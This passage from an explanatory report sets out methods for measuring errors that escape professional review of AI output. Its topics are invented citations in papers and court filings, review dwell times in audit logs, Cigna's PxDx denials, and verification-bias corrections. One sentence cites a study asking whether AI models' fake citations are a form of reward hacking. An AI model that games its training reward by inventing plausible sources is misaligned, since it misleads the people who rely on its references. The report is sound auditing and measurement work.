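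Conference reviewers also miss these errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked papers from language-processing conferences and found invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) from 2024 and 275 (2.59%) from 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026, organisers of the ACL conference checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100. Peer reviewers had already passed all of these papers, but the organisers could still act because the check took place before publication.

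These studies cannot show how many invented references authors removed before submitting. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, AI models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. Researchers would also need the AI's original suggestions to calculate what fraction of invented references escape authors' review.

### Court decisions on invented cases

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and AI models invent those too. The best-known list of examples is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

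Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database records court decisions. He explains that it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and that it does not cover all fake citations. A fake citation appears there only if somebody notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision.

Opposing lawyers do not always catch fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a judge who criticised a lawyer for not spotting the fake cases in an opponent's brief. The lawyer admitted he had not looked at the cases the brief cited. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes another decision, in which the court warned that citation errors may go undetected unless lawyers flag them more diligently.

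Most of the cases in the database also involve no professional sign-off, because they concern people representing themselves, while more than 800 concern licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Only the lawyers' cases are comparable to a doctor signing a faulty note.

Other lists depend on court decisions too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three lists in early June 2026. Charlotin's had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797, respectively. Researchers could use capture–recapture to estimate from the overlap how many decisions all three had missed, but this would not reveal fake citations that no judge mentioned.

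Courts do not publish the number of filings that lawyers draft with AI, so the database has no denominator. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that the federal courts also have no central record of filings that contain AI hallucinations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate leaves out errors that nobody caught, and its denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI.

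Better denominators may be possible. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used writing style to estimate that AI had helped draft 13.9% of recent complaints in certain federal cases, excluding those on standard forms. But these complaints were filed by people without lawyers, and the study did not look for fake citations.

The lack of a denominator also makes trends hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure will probably rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools, which is plausible, although the tools have not improved steadily. When Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks, the share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.23% with one from 2024, then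 rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The decline could also mean that lawyers are checking more carefully, or that judges mention fake citations less often now that such citations are familiar.

Robert reports that Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases there are. Charlotin may be right, but his database can't show this because it has no information about filings that nobody checked.

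### Checking a sample of filings

No published study appears to have checked a random sample of court filings for invented citations. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes a test of the company's own software on 2,073 citations in 68 filings by lawyers. The test found severe problems with 8.4% of the citations, but courts had already sanctioned or criticised all of these filings, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate in filings generally.

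The closest thing to a scan that counts errors against a known total covers judges' decisions rather than lawyers' filings. Canadian Lawyer's *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* reports that Courtready, a company that sells legal research tools, checked nearly 2,500 decisions of Canada's Federal Court from January 2025 to August 2026. It found 38 with a wrong citation, or about 1.5%. In each, the judge had named one case but given the code of another, a mistake that people also make when copying. Running the same check on decisions from before 2022 would show how much of the 1.5% is ordinary human error.

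Even after a judge has examined a false citation, it can be unclear whether AI produced it. In a separate search, Courtready found 111 Canadian decisions that discussed citations nobody could verify. The courts found or presumed that AI was involved in 82 of them and made no such finding in the other 29. Invented citations also predate AI chatbots, and Liu and colleagues point to an American example from 2009.

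A study of filings could combine the methods used on scientific papers. Researchers would draw random briefs from 2019 and 2026, look up every citation and compare the share they could not match for each year. Hicks describes free software from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. If 1% of the 2026 briefs contained an invented case, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such briefs.

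Looking up a case is less conclusive than looking up an article, however. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked citations that AI models had produced, and it classed legal citations missing from CourtListener as unverifiable instead of fabricated. Someone would have to search for those in a paid service such as Westlaw. The software would also have to compare names, because an invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model gave the title "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" to a citation that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

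Fabricated cases can also enter legal databases. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had made up, and he attached one of the fake decisions to his own decision. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the fake decision's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days and now add warnings to decisions that discuss such cases.

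### Real sources cited for the wrong thing

Looking up a citation shows only that the source exists. A lawyer may cite a real case for a claim it does not support, or rely on a decision that a higher court has since overturned. Liu and colleagues describe a brief claiming that a Pennsylvania court had emphasised the need to prove the exact words of a defamatory statement. The case was real, so a lookup would have found it, but the decision contained no such statement.

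Researchers also cite real references that do not support their claims. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than inventing references, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are the bigger problem and that the Lancet audit had gone after "low-hanging fruit".

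AI can look for some of these errors by reading the source. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 with search tools found 83.2% of the planted misrepresentations and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because it often had no access to the page numbering. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need people to read a sample of the sources to learn how many misrepresentations the AI missed and how many of its warnings were wrong.

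If more journals and law firms automatically check that cited sources exist, invented references should become rarer in published papers and court filings, while citations that misuse real sources remain. A drop in fake citations would then be weak evidence that authors and lawyers were reading their sources. To measure that, an auditor could randomly sample citations from papers or briefs and ask a specialist to find the passage that supports each claim. Auditing texts from before 2022 in the same way would provide a baseline.

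## Records of how long reviewers spent

The software that professionals use to approve AI output usually records when they opened and signed each item. The time between the two is called the dwell time. A very short dwell time can show that the reviewer had no chance to find an error, though dwell time can't show whether the item contained one.

### From an audit log to a dwell time

An audit log is a chronological record of what each user did in a computer system. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that nearly all electronic health record systems keep one. The log shows who logged in, when and from where, which parts of a chart they viewed, and what they entered, changed or printed. Clinicians don't normally see the log, but lawyers can use it in malpractice cases, for example to find out whether a doctor saw an important note immediately or hours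 later.

Some software also records scrolling. An invented log for one AI-drafted reply to a patient might contain these entries:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Opens the message and draft |
| 09:14:21 | Scrolls to the end of the draft |
| 09:14:30 | Starts typing |
| 09:14:52 | Stops typing |
| 09:15:01 | Signs and sends |

The dwell time is 56 seconds. The doctor spent 22 of those typing, which leaves at most 34 for reading the patient's message and checking the draft.

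*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used audit logs to time 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital as they answered 919 messages. The clinicians could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between viewing the message and starting the reply, then 74 seconds to finish it. Those who started from a blank page took 34 seconds to start and 88 seconds to finish. The median total time was nearly the same, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 seconds without it, so the drafts seem to have replaced some writing time with reading time.

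Clinicians took about the same time to start a reply whether the draft was short or long: 56 seconds for short drafts (median 34 words) and 55 seconds for long ones (median 100 words). Adults read about four words a second, so the long drafts should have taken about 16 seconds more to read. The clinicians may have skimmed them or read them while editing, which took 145 seconds for long drafts and 43 for short ones. The study did not measure how many errors the drafts contained or how many the clinicians caught.

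The measured time also depends on when timing starts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues counted from the last time the clinician viewed the message. If a doctor read a message at nine, looked up a test result and came back at eleven, only the second visit would count. They also excluded messages with more than ten minutes before the reply or more than six minutes of drafting, because the clinician had probably been interrupted. These exclusions make sense for measuring a typical reply, but the shortest times matter most in an audit of escaped errors.

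### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for review time comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system. The system compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or treatment isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a medical director to deny. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

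According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. If she worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds per claim. This upper limit depends only on the number of denials and the hours worked, so it would hold even if the 1.2-second average were wrong.

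One of the claims she denied was from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer then decided that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a spokesperson calls PxDx a simple tool to speed up payments to physicians and says the press had grossly mischaracterised it. Cigna told Healthcare Dive that the system does not use AI and applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A list of accepted pairings is much simpler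 than a language model, but for measuring review the situation is the same, since software proposes a decision and a professional signs it.

Cigna also says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. The company says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

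The figure may not be a sum of individually timed reviews. Angry Bear's *Click and close* quotes a later ProPublica article about Cigna's productivity dashboards for January and February 2022. The dashboards gave each type of task a "handle time", which Cigna described as the average time its medical directors took. If the 1.2 seconds is a handle time, it can't show how much the time varied between claims. According to Ethical Psychology (2024), Cigna called the dashboard inaccurate and warned that calculations based on it might be inaccurate too, but would not say what was wrong with it.

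### The PxDx lawsuits

Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California in July 2023, and others joined later. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that PxDx decided instead.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support them, but let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and broken California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that its process satisfied the policies because doctors controlled PxDx. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*,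 quotes Drozd's reply that the policies did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News explains that a ruling at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible, so Cigna can still win on the facts.

Drozd also dismissed three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company did not use PxDx to deny their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. An auditor would face the same problem without a record of which decisions the software had proposed.

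By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to set deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the two remaining named plaintiffs to apply for class-action status and March 2027 for the final brief on that question. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs are sharing evidence with a similar case in Connecticut. If the documents include the time of each approval, experts in either case could replace the disputed average with the actual range of times.

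### What a minimum reading time can prove

If nobody can read a file in less than a certain time, an approval below that minimum was not a real review. The reviewer catches none of the AI's errors in those files, so the errors escape at the raw error rate. Write u for the share of outputs approved below the minimum and p for the raw error rate among those outputs. Then

escaped errors as a share of all outputs ≥ u × p

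The remaining outputs may contain escaped errors too, so this is only a lower limit.

Suppose a hospital's doctors sign 10,000 AI-drafted referral letters of about 300 words each. Reading one at four words a second takes 75 seconds. The hospital sets a cautious minimum of 20 seconds, which would require reading 15 words a second. According to its logs, doctors signed 2,500 letters faster than that without changing them, so u is 25%. Auditors compare a random 300 of those letters with the patients' records and find errors in 24, so p is 8%. Escaped errors therefore affect at least 25% × 8%, or 2%, of all the letters. The 95% confidence interval for p is about 5% to 12%, which puts the lower limit on the share of letters with escaped errors between 1.3% and 2.9%.

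The log supplies only the 25%. If the auditors had found errors in 1% of the sample, the lower limit would be 0.25%, and if they had found errors in 20%, it would be 5%. The auditors also need to sample from the quickly signed letters, because doctors may hurry through simple ones in which the AI makes fewer mistakes. If the AI's error rate is 8% overall but 3% in those letters, using the overall rate would give a lower limit of 2% instead of the correct 0.75%.

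Checking these letters is easier than most audits because the doctors signed the AI's drafts unchanged. Any error in a signed letter was therefore also in the draft, so the auditors don't need a stored copy of the draft to confirm it.

An average can also give a lower limit for u when individual times are missing. If the reported average is right, Cigna's doctors spent about 360,000 seconds on 300,000 denials. They could have spent 30 seconds or more on at most 12,000 of them, even if they spent no time on the others. In general, the share of items that received at least m seconds cannot exceed the average time in seconds divided by m.

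| Minimum time for a real review | Most denials that could have received it | Share of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 72,000 | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 12,000 | 4% |
| 4 minutes | 1,500 | 0.5% |

According to Ethical Psychology, former Cigna medical director Debby Day said Cigna expected directors to review cases in as little as four minutes, which she considered too rushed. These were cases nurses had flagged or were unsure about, so they probably needed more thought than a routine blood test.

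The right minimum review time depends on what the medical director was supposed to check. Comparing two codes with a policy might take an expert five or ten seconds, but reading a patient's file takes minutes. If the average is correct, most of the 300,000 denials did not get an individual review by either standard.

That still doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If an error means that PxDx misapplied Cigna's list, p could be close to zero, because comparing codes is easy for software. If it means that the patient needed the test, van Terheyden's denial was an error even though the software followed the list. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that it was designed to stop claims for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or harmful. He may be right about most of them. Appeals don't settle the question, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.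 Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that about 80% of appealed Cigna denials were overturned, but if both figures applied to PxDx, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

### Why a longer time does not prove a better review

A doctor may open a letter, answer the phone for two minutes and sign without reading. The dwell time will look long enough for reading, and a ten-minute cut-off for interruptions will not exclude the call. Scrolling is slightly better evidence, since a doctor who never reached the second page can't have read it, but people can also scroll without reading.

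Reviewers can also work outside the window that the software times, so a short time in that window is evidence of a missing review only if the reviewer couldn't have done the work elsewhere. A radiologist may study a scan for ten minutes in an image viewer, then open the drafted report and sign it after five seconds. If the viewer and the reporting software keep separate logs, an auditor has to combine them before deciding that the radiologist didn't look at the scan.

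Batch approval makes average review times hard to interpret. Suppose a medical director receives 50 claims that all pair the same blood test with the same diagnosis. She spends a minute checking the policy, finds that it excludes the test for that diagnosis, and denies all 50. The average is 1.2 seconds per claim, although she reviewed the rule that applied to them. She could have caught a mistake in the rule, but not a detail in one patient's file that justified an exception. If the software starts timing only when she selects the batch, it may record almost none of the minute she spent checking the policy.

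Experts can also be quick and right. At Northwestern Medicine, radiologists spent 29 seconds less on documentation with AI drafts, and reviewers found no significant difference in accuracy. Slow reviewers can still miss errors, especially omissions. A doctor could spend five minutes editing a letter that leaves out a patient's chest pain without remembering that the patient had mentioned it.

A change in the total time clinicians spend on notes is weak evidence of how much they check an AI scribe's text. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, average time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment after clinicians got a scribe, while the average progress note grew by about 5%. Clinicians had spent that time mostly on writing before, and afterwards it included checking the AI's text. They could have checked every line and still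 saved time because they had less to type. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared clinicians with and without a scribe. Median time in notes fell by half a minute among those with one and by 0.2 minutes among those without, so some of the saving might have happened anyway.

Editing time varies widely. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI's note took an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length, or a little over two minutes for a 15-minute visit. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. The difference could reflect the length of the notes, the quality of the drafts or how carefully people worked.

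Time spent reading original records may matter as much as time spent on the AI's text. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that 17 clinicians with AI summaries of past visits cut their average chart review from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit. They may have found the same information faster, or they may have relied on the summaries and opened fewer of the notes that could have revealed a mistake. A log of which notes they opened would help show which happened.

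Many researchers measure the amount of editing instead of the time spent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations that compared AI drafts with physicians' real replies to estimate how much editing the drafts would need. The team plans to measure actual editing time in later work. Neither editing time nor the share of words changed in a clinical note measures the proportion of errors that reviewers catch.

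### Calibrating the log against known errors

To see how review time relates to errors caught, an organisation can look up how long reviewers spent on cases whose outcome it already knows, such as cases with planted errors, letters audited against patients' records, or mammograms on which a later review found a visible cancer. It can then calculate the share of errors caught for each range of times.

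Suppose the hospital with 10,000 letters does this and finds the catch rates below. The AI's raw error rate is 8% in every group.

| Reading time | Share of letters | Catch rate | Escaped errors as a share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 25% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 20 to 60 seconds | 45% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Over 60 seconds | 30% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.5% |

The hospital can now use the log to watch for changes between audits. If the share of letters signed in under 20 seconds rose to 40% and the other two groups shrank in proportion, the estimated share of letters with an escaped error would rise from 4.5% to 5.2%. This estimate assumes that the AI's error rate and the catch rate in each group stay the same, so the hospital would have to repeat the calibration after a software update.

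Correcting an error takes time, which can make slow review look more effective than it is. Two doctors might each read a letter for 15 seconds. One misses a wrong dose and signs. The other notices it and spends 30 seconds fixing it, so her dwell time is 45 seconds. If this happened often, longer dwell times in the log would be associated with catching more errors, even though both doctors had read for the same time. Stopping the clock at the first edit can make quick review look more effective instead, because a doctor who spots an error in the first line starts typing before reading the rest. Subtracting the typing time from the total is better, as in the log of the patient reply.

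Complicated letters can also distort the results, because doctors spend longer on them and their errors may be harder to see. The catch rate could therefore be lower for long reading times even if extra time helps. The hospital should compare letters of similar length and difficulty, preferably signed by the same doctors. Each comparison also needs enough known errors to estimate the catch rate precisely.

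### When reviewers know they are being timed

Timing reviewers can change how they review, and the direction depends on what their employer rewards. A reviewer pressed for speed has a reason to sign sooner. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* reports that the company tracked every minute its doctors spent on coverage decisions, and that Day, the doctor in the title, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right.

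A minimum time would lengthen the recorded times without necessarily improving the review. If a hospital required doctors to keep each letter open for at least 20 seconds, some would read more carefully, and others would open five letters at once and sign them when the time was up. An auditor could look for overlapping windows, long periods without scrolling, or a cluster of approvals just after 20 seconds. But catch rates measured before the rule would no longer apply, because a letter open for 25 seconds might now have received no attention.

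Since most health record systems already keep logs, a hospital can start with the months before it told anyone about the measurement. Dwell times from those months reflect ordinary work, apart from the effect of any productivity targets already in place. For later months, the hospital could report results for whole departments and keep dwell time out of individual appraisals, so that doctors have less reason to manipulate it. It would still need to check periodically how doctors do on new cases with known errors, because longer dwell times are an improvement only if doctors also catch more of the AI's mistakes.

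## Why recorded rates are usually too low, and how to correct them

Each of the seven methods has a gap that affects whether its figures are likely to be too low or too high. For example, a time log covers every output a professional signs but doesn't record the correct answers. An insurance appeal supplies a second answer, but only for denials that somebody contested.

| Case | Source of truth | Share of outputs checked | Who chooses them | Delay | What it estimates | Likely bias |
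|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Later cancer diagnosis | Nearly all | Nobody | One to three years | Residual error rate | Either way: many cancers were not visible, and slow-growing ones surface later |
| Radiology reports | Second reading | A small sample | Software or reviewers | Days to months | Residual error rate | Too low if reviewers see the signed report, too high if every disagreement counts |
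| Insurance denials | Decision on appeal | About one in nine (Medicare Advantage, 2024) | Patients and doctors | Days to months | Overturn rate | Probably too high for denials in general |
| Planted errors | The experimenter's list | Test items only | The experimenter | None | Catch rate | Catch rate too high, so escapes too low |
| Clinical notes | Recording of the visit | A small sample | Researchers | Days to weeks, before deletion | Raw and residual error rates | Either way: some facts are never spoken, and some speakers are wrong |
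| Citations | Databases of articles and cases | Most journal references, few court filings | Software or judges | None for a lookup | Residual error rate | Too low: real sources cited for the wrong thing pass |
| Time logs | None | All | Nobody | None | Share signed too fast for a real review | Too low: a long time does not prove a review |

The methods that cover nearly every case rely on a registry or a computer. When a person has to judge each case, the method covers only a small sample or the cases that somebody disputed.

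### How errors drop out of the count

Recorded rates are too low mainly because nobody checks most signed outputs again, so the errors in them aren't counted. Checking more of them helps, but a second reader who sees the signed answer tends to accept it. A second reader with the same training as the first may also have the same blind spots, and so may the AI. Harm can also appear years later, or at another hospital that has no reason to tell the first. Omissions, such as a missing warning, are especially easy to miss because there is nothing on the page to question.

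Hospitals lose track of harm to patients in several of these ways. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the HHS inspector general asked hospitals whether they had recorded harm events that an earlier investigation had found among Medicare patients. Of 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or about 35%.

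Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18% they said that recording such events wasn't standard practice. OR Manager (2025) adds that 20% could not be distinguished from the patient's underlying illness and 4% occurred after discharge.

According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they reported five.

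The 35% can't be used to scale up a count of escaped AI errors, because these cases were not AI errors and harm can occur without any mistake. But in these cases a patient had been harmed, and staff have even less reason to report a wrong detail in a letter that has not yet hurt anyone.

### When a published figure is too high

Some published rates are too high. Overturn rates cover only the denials that someone appealed, and voluntary reviews of radiology reports over-represent disagreements. Reviewers who know where a tumour grew may also judge an unclear mammogram to be an obvious miss.

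The number of errors found is usually a lower limit on the number that exist. If auditors confirm D errors among N signed outputs, the residual error rate is at least D/N. This holds only if the D errors are real, so an organisation first has to remove false alarms and judgements based on hindsight.

A rate calculated from selected cases will be too high if people select the cases that look wrong, and too low if reviewers skip the difficult ones.

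### Correcting for the outputs nobody checked

Suppose a group of clinics signs 10,000 AI-drafted replies to patients in a year. Patients complain about 500 of them, and an investigation finds that 100 of those replies were wrong. The recorded error rate is 1%.

The group then draws a random 200 of the 9,500 replies that nobody complained about and finds errors in four, or 2%. If 2% of all 9,500 are wrong, about 190 errors went unreported. Adding the 100 known errors gives 290, or 2.9% of all replies.

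The same data can produce very different percentages:

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 10,000 | 1.0% | Errors found through complaints, as a share of all replies |
| 100 / 500 | 20% | Share of the disputed replies that were wrong |
| 104 / 700 | 14.9% | Share of the checked replies that were wrong |
| (100 + 190) / 10,000 | 2.9% | Estimated residual error rate |

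In general, divide the outputs into groups. If group k has Nₖ outputs, and auditors check nₖ of them and find eₖ wrong, then

residual error rate = Σ Nₖ(eₖ / nₖ) / N

where N is the total number of outputs. Each group counts in proportion to its real size, however many of its outputs the auditors checked.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this kind of correction in 1983 to deal with verification bias in studies of medical tests. In the clinics' example, complaints correspond to the test. They had exposed 100 of the 104 errors among the checked replies, or 96%, but after the correction they had exposed 100 of about 290, or 34%. The change was smaller in a real study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, where the correction lowered the test's sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

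The estimate of 2.9% is rough because it is based on only four errors in 200 undisputed replies. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among undisputed replies runs from about 0.55% to 5.0%, or between 52 and 479 unreported errors. The residual error rate could therefore be from about 1.5% to 5.8%, and even the lower end is well above the recorded 1%.

One more or one fewer error in the sample would have changed the estimate to 3.4% or 2.4%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) reports the same weakness in medical research. One published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the corrected sensitivity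 from 65% to only 68% or 62%.

So the width of the range depends more on the number of errors the auditors find than on the share of outputs they check. If the clinics had checked 2,000 undisputed replies and found 40 wrong, the estimate would still be 2.9%, but the range would narrow to about 2.4–3.6%.

### What can make the correction wrong

The calculation assumes that the checked outputs in each group are typical of that group. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the records may not show why some patients were checked. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy despite a clear scan because the patient looked ill.

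An auditor can make the assumption true by drawing cases at random, but loses that guarantee if staff replace inconvenient cases or skip long ones. If that has already happened, the organisation can adjust the rate in two ways, though neither shows what was in the skipped cases. Multiple imputation fills in each missing result several times with plausible values from similar cases. The organisation can also recalculate the rate on the assumption that the skipped cases had, say, twice as many errors.

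A second assumption is that auditors recognise every error. If they investigate complaints thoroughly but notice only half the errors in the random sample, there are about 380 unreported errors, not 190, and the residual error rate is 4.8%.

Such a difference in thoroughness can easily arise by accident. An investigator handling a complaint will probably call the patient and read the whole file, while an auditor with 200 routine replies may just compare each with the medication list. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification. In their example, a test for ruling out elbow fractures, patients who couldn't fully straighten the arm had an X-ray, while most of the others received only a follow-up phone call. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of cleared patients who really had no fracture fell below the required 97%.

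If the clinics draw their sample in January, a reply from December may not have had time to attract a complaint. Any error in it could then be counted in the random sample this year and again among the complaints next year. The clinics should choose a cut-off, such as six months after sign-off, and ignore later complaints when they sort the replies into groups.

### A workable audit

An audit needs software that saves the AI's original output before anyone signs it and keeps it beside the signed version. For AI scribes, the software should also keep the recording. Privacy rules need not prevent this. NHS England accepts monitoring a tool's performance as a justification for keeping material, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

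A computer then draws the random sample. For each reply, the auditor reads the patient's message and record, writes down what a correct answer must contain, and only then opens the two versions, without knowing who signed the reply. Comparing the versions shows which errors escaped review, so one sample of all replies can provide the raw error rate, the catch rate and the residual error rate.

Auditing a larger share of risky outputs shows where errors concentrate. Suppose reviewers sent 2,000 of the clinics' 9,500 undisputed replies within a few seconds of opening them. Auditors check 300 of these and find 18 wrong (6%), then check 400 of the other 7,500 and find 4 wrong (1%).

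| Group | Replies | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew a complaint | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Signed within seconds | 2,000 | 300 | 18 | 120 |
| All others | 7,500 | 400 | 4 | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,200 | 122 | 295 |

The estimated residual error rate is 2.95%, with a range of roughly 2.2% to 4.3%. Without reweighting, the 122 errors in 1,200 checked replies would give a rate of 10.2%. The groups can also combine several warning signs, such as a quick signature and an unedited draft. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests at once.

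An audit can concentrate too much on the risky group. If the auditors had checked 600 quick replies and only 100 of the others, they might have found one error among those 100. The error rate for the largest group could then be anywhere from almost zero to more than 5%, which would mean over 400 errors.

To learn how reliable the auditors are, the organisation can mix in replies that it already knows to be right or wrong. Write s for the share of real errors that the auditors recognise and f for the share of correct replies that they wrongly reject. Then

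true share wrong = (observed share wrong − f) / (s − f)

The first audit found 2% of the undisputed replies wrong. If the auditors recognise 80% of errors and never reject a correct reply, the true share is 2.5%, and the residual error rate for all replies rises from 2.9% to 3.4%. But if they also reject 1% of correct replies, the true share is about 1.3%, and the residual error rate falls to 2.2%. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely would take hundreds of known correct replies, so having a second auditor check each alleged error is more practical.

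The published result should give the number of outputs signed, the number checked in each group, the number of errors and the range. A reader can then tell a rate based on four errors from one based on 40.

### An existing programme outside AI

American unemployment insurance already has an audit much like this. The US Department of Labor has state agencies draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them. The audit does not depend on anyone appealing. Participation is mandatory, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025).

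The samples are small. An illustrative report that the Department of Labor prepared for a fictitious "State ZZ" has 128 completed cases from a population of 24,304 denials over earnings. The estimated share of improper denials is 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it would be enough for a state to see that it has a problem.

For denials over how a worker left a job, the same report gives an error rate of 0.76% plus or minus 1.48 points, a range that includes negative rates. The figure corresponds to one improper denial in 131. An exact method gives a range from just above zero to about 4.2%, so the simple formula behind the first range also puts the upper limit much too low, at about 2.2%.

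### AI rules and guidance from 2025 and 2026

No rule or guidance on AI from 2025 or 2026 appears to require an organisation to measure and publish how often errors remain after professional sign-off. The closest is Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme. Since January 2026, technology companies in the programme have used AI and similar tools to review requests in six states for selected services under traditional Medicare.

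CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. CMS also promises regular audits of whether decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria. These audits could measure how often refusals are still wrong after clinician review, but the document doesn't specify whether CMS will draw the cases at random, check them blind or publish the results.

The companies also have a financial reason to refuse requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for a refusal at 25% of what Medicare would typically have spent, after a deduction for savings that existed before the programme. For a $10,000 service, that is $2,500 before the deduction. CMS then multiplies all of a company's payments for the quarter by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on its quality score, so the worst score reduces the $2,500 to $2,250. EFF, a digital rights group, calls this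 penalty weak. CMS can also demand corrective action or remove a company from the programme. It takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds, but this does not address wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

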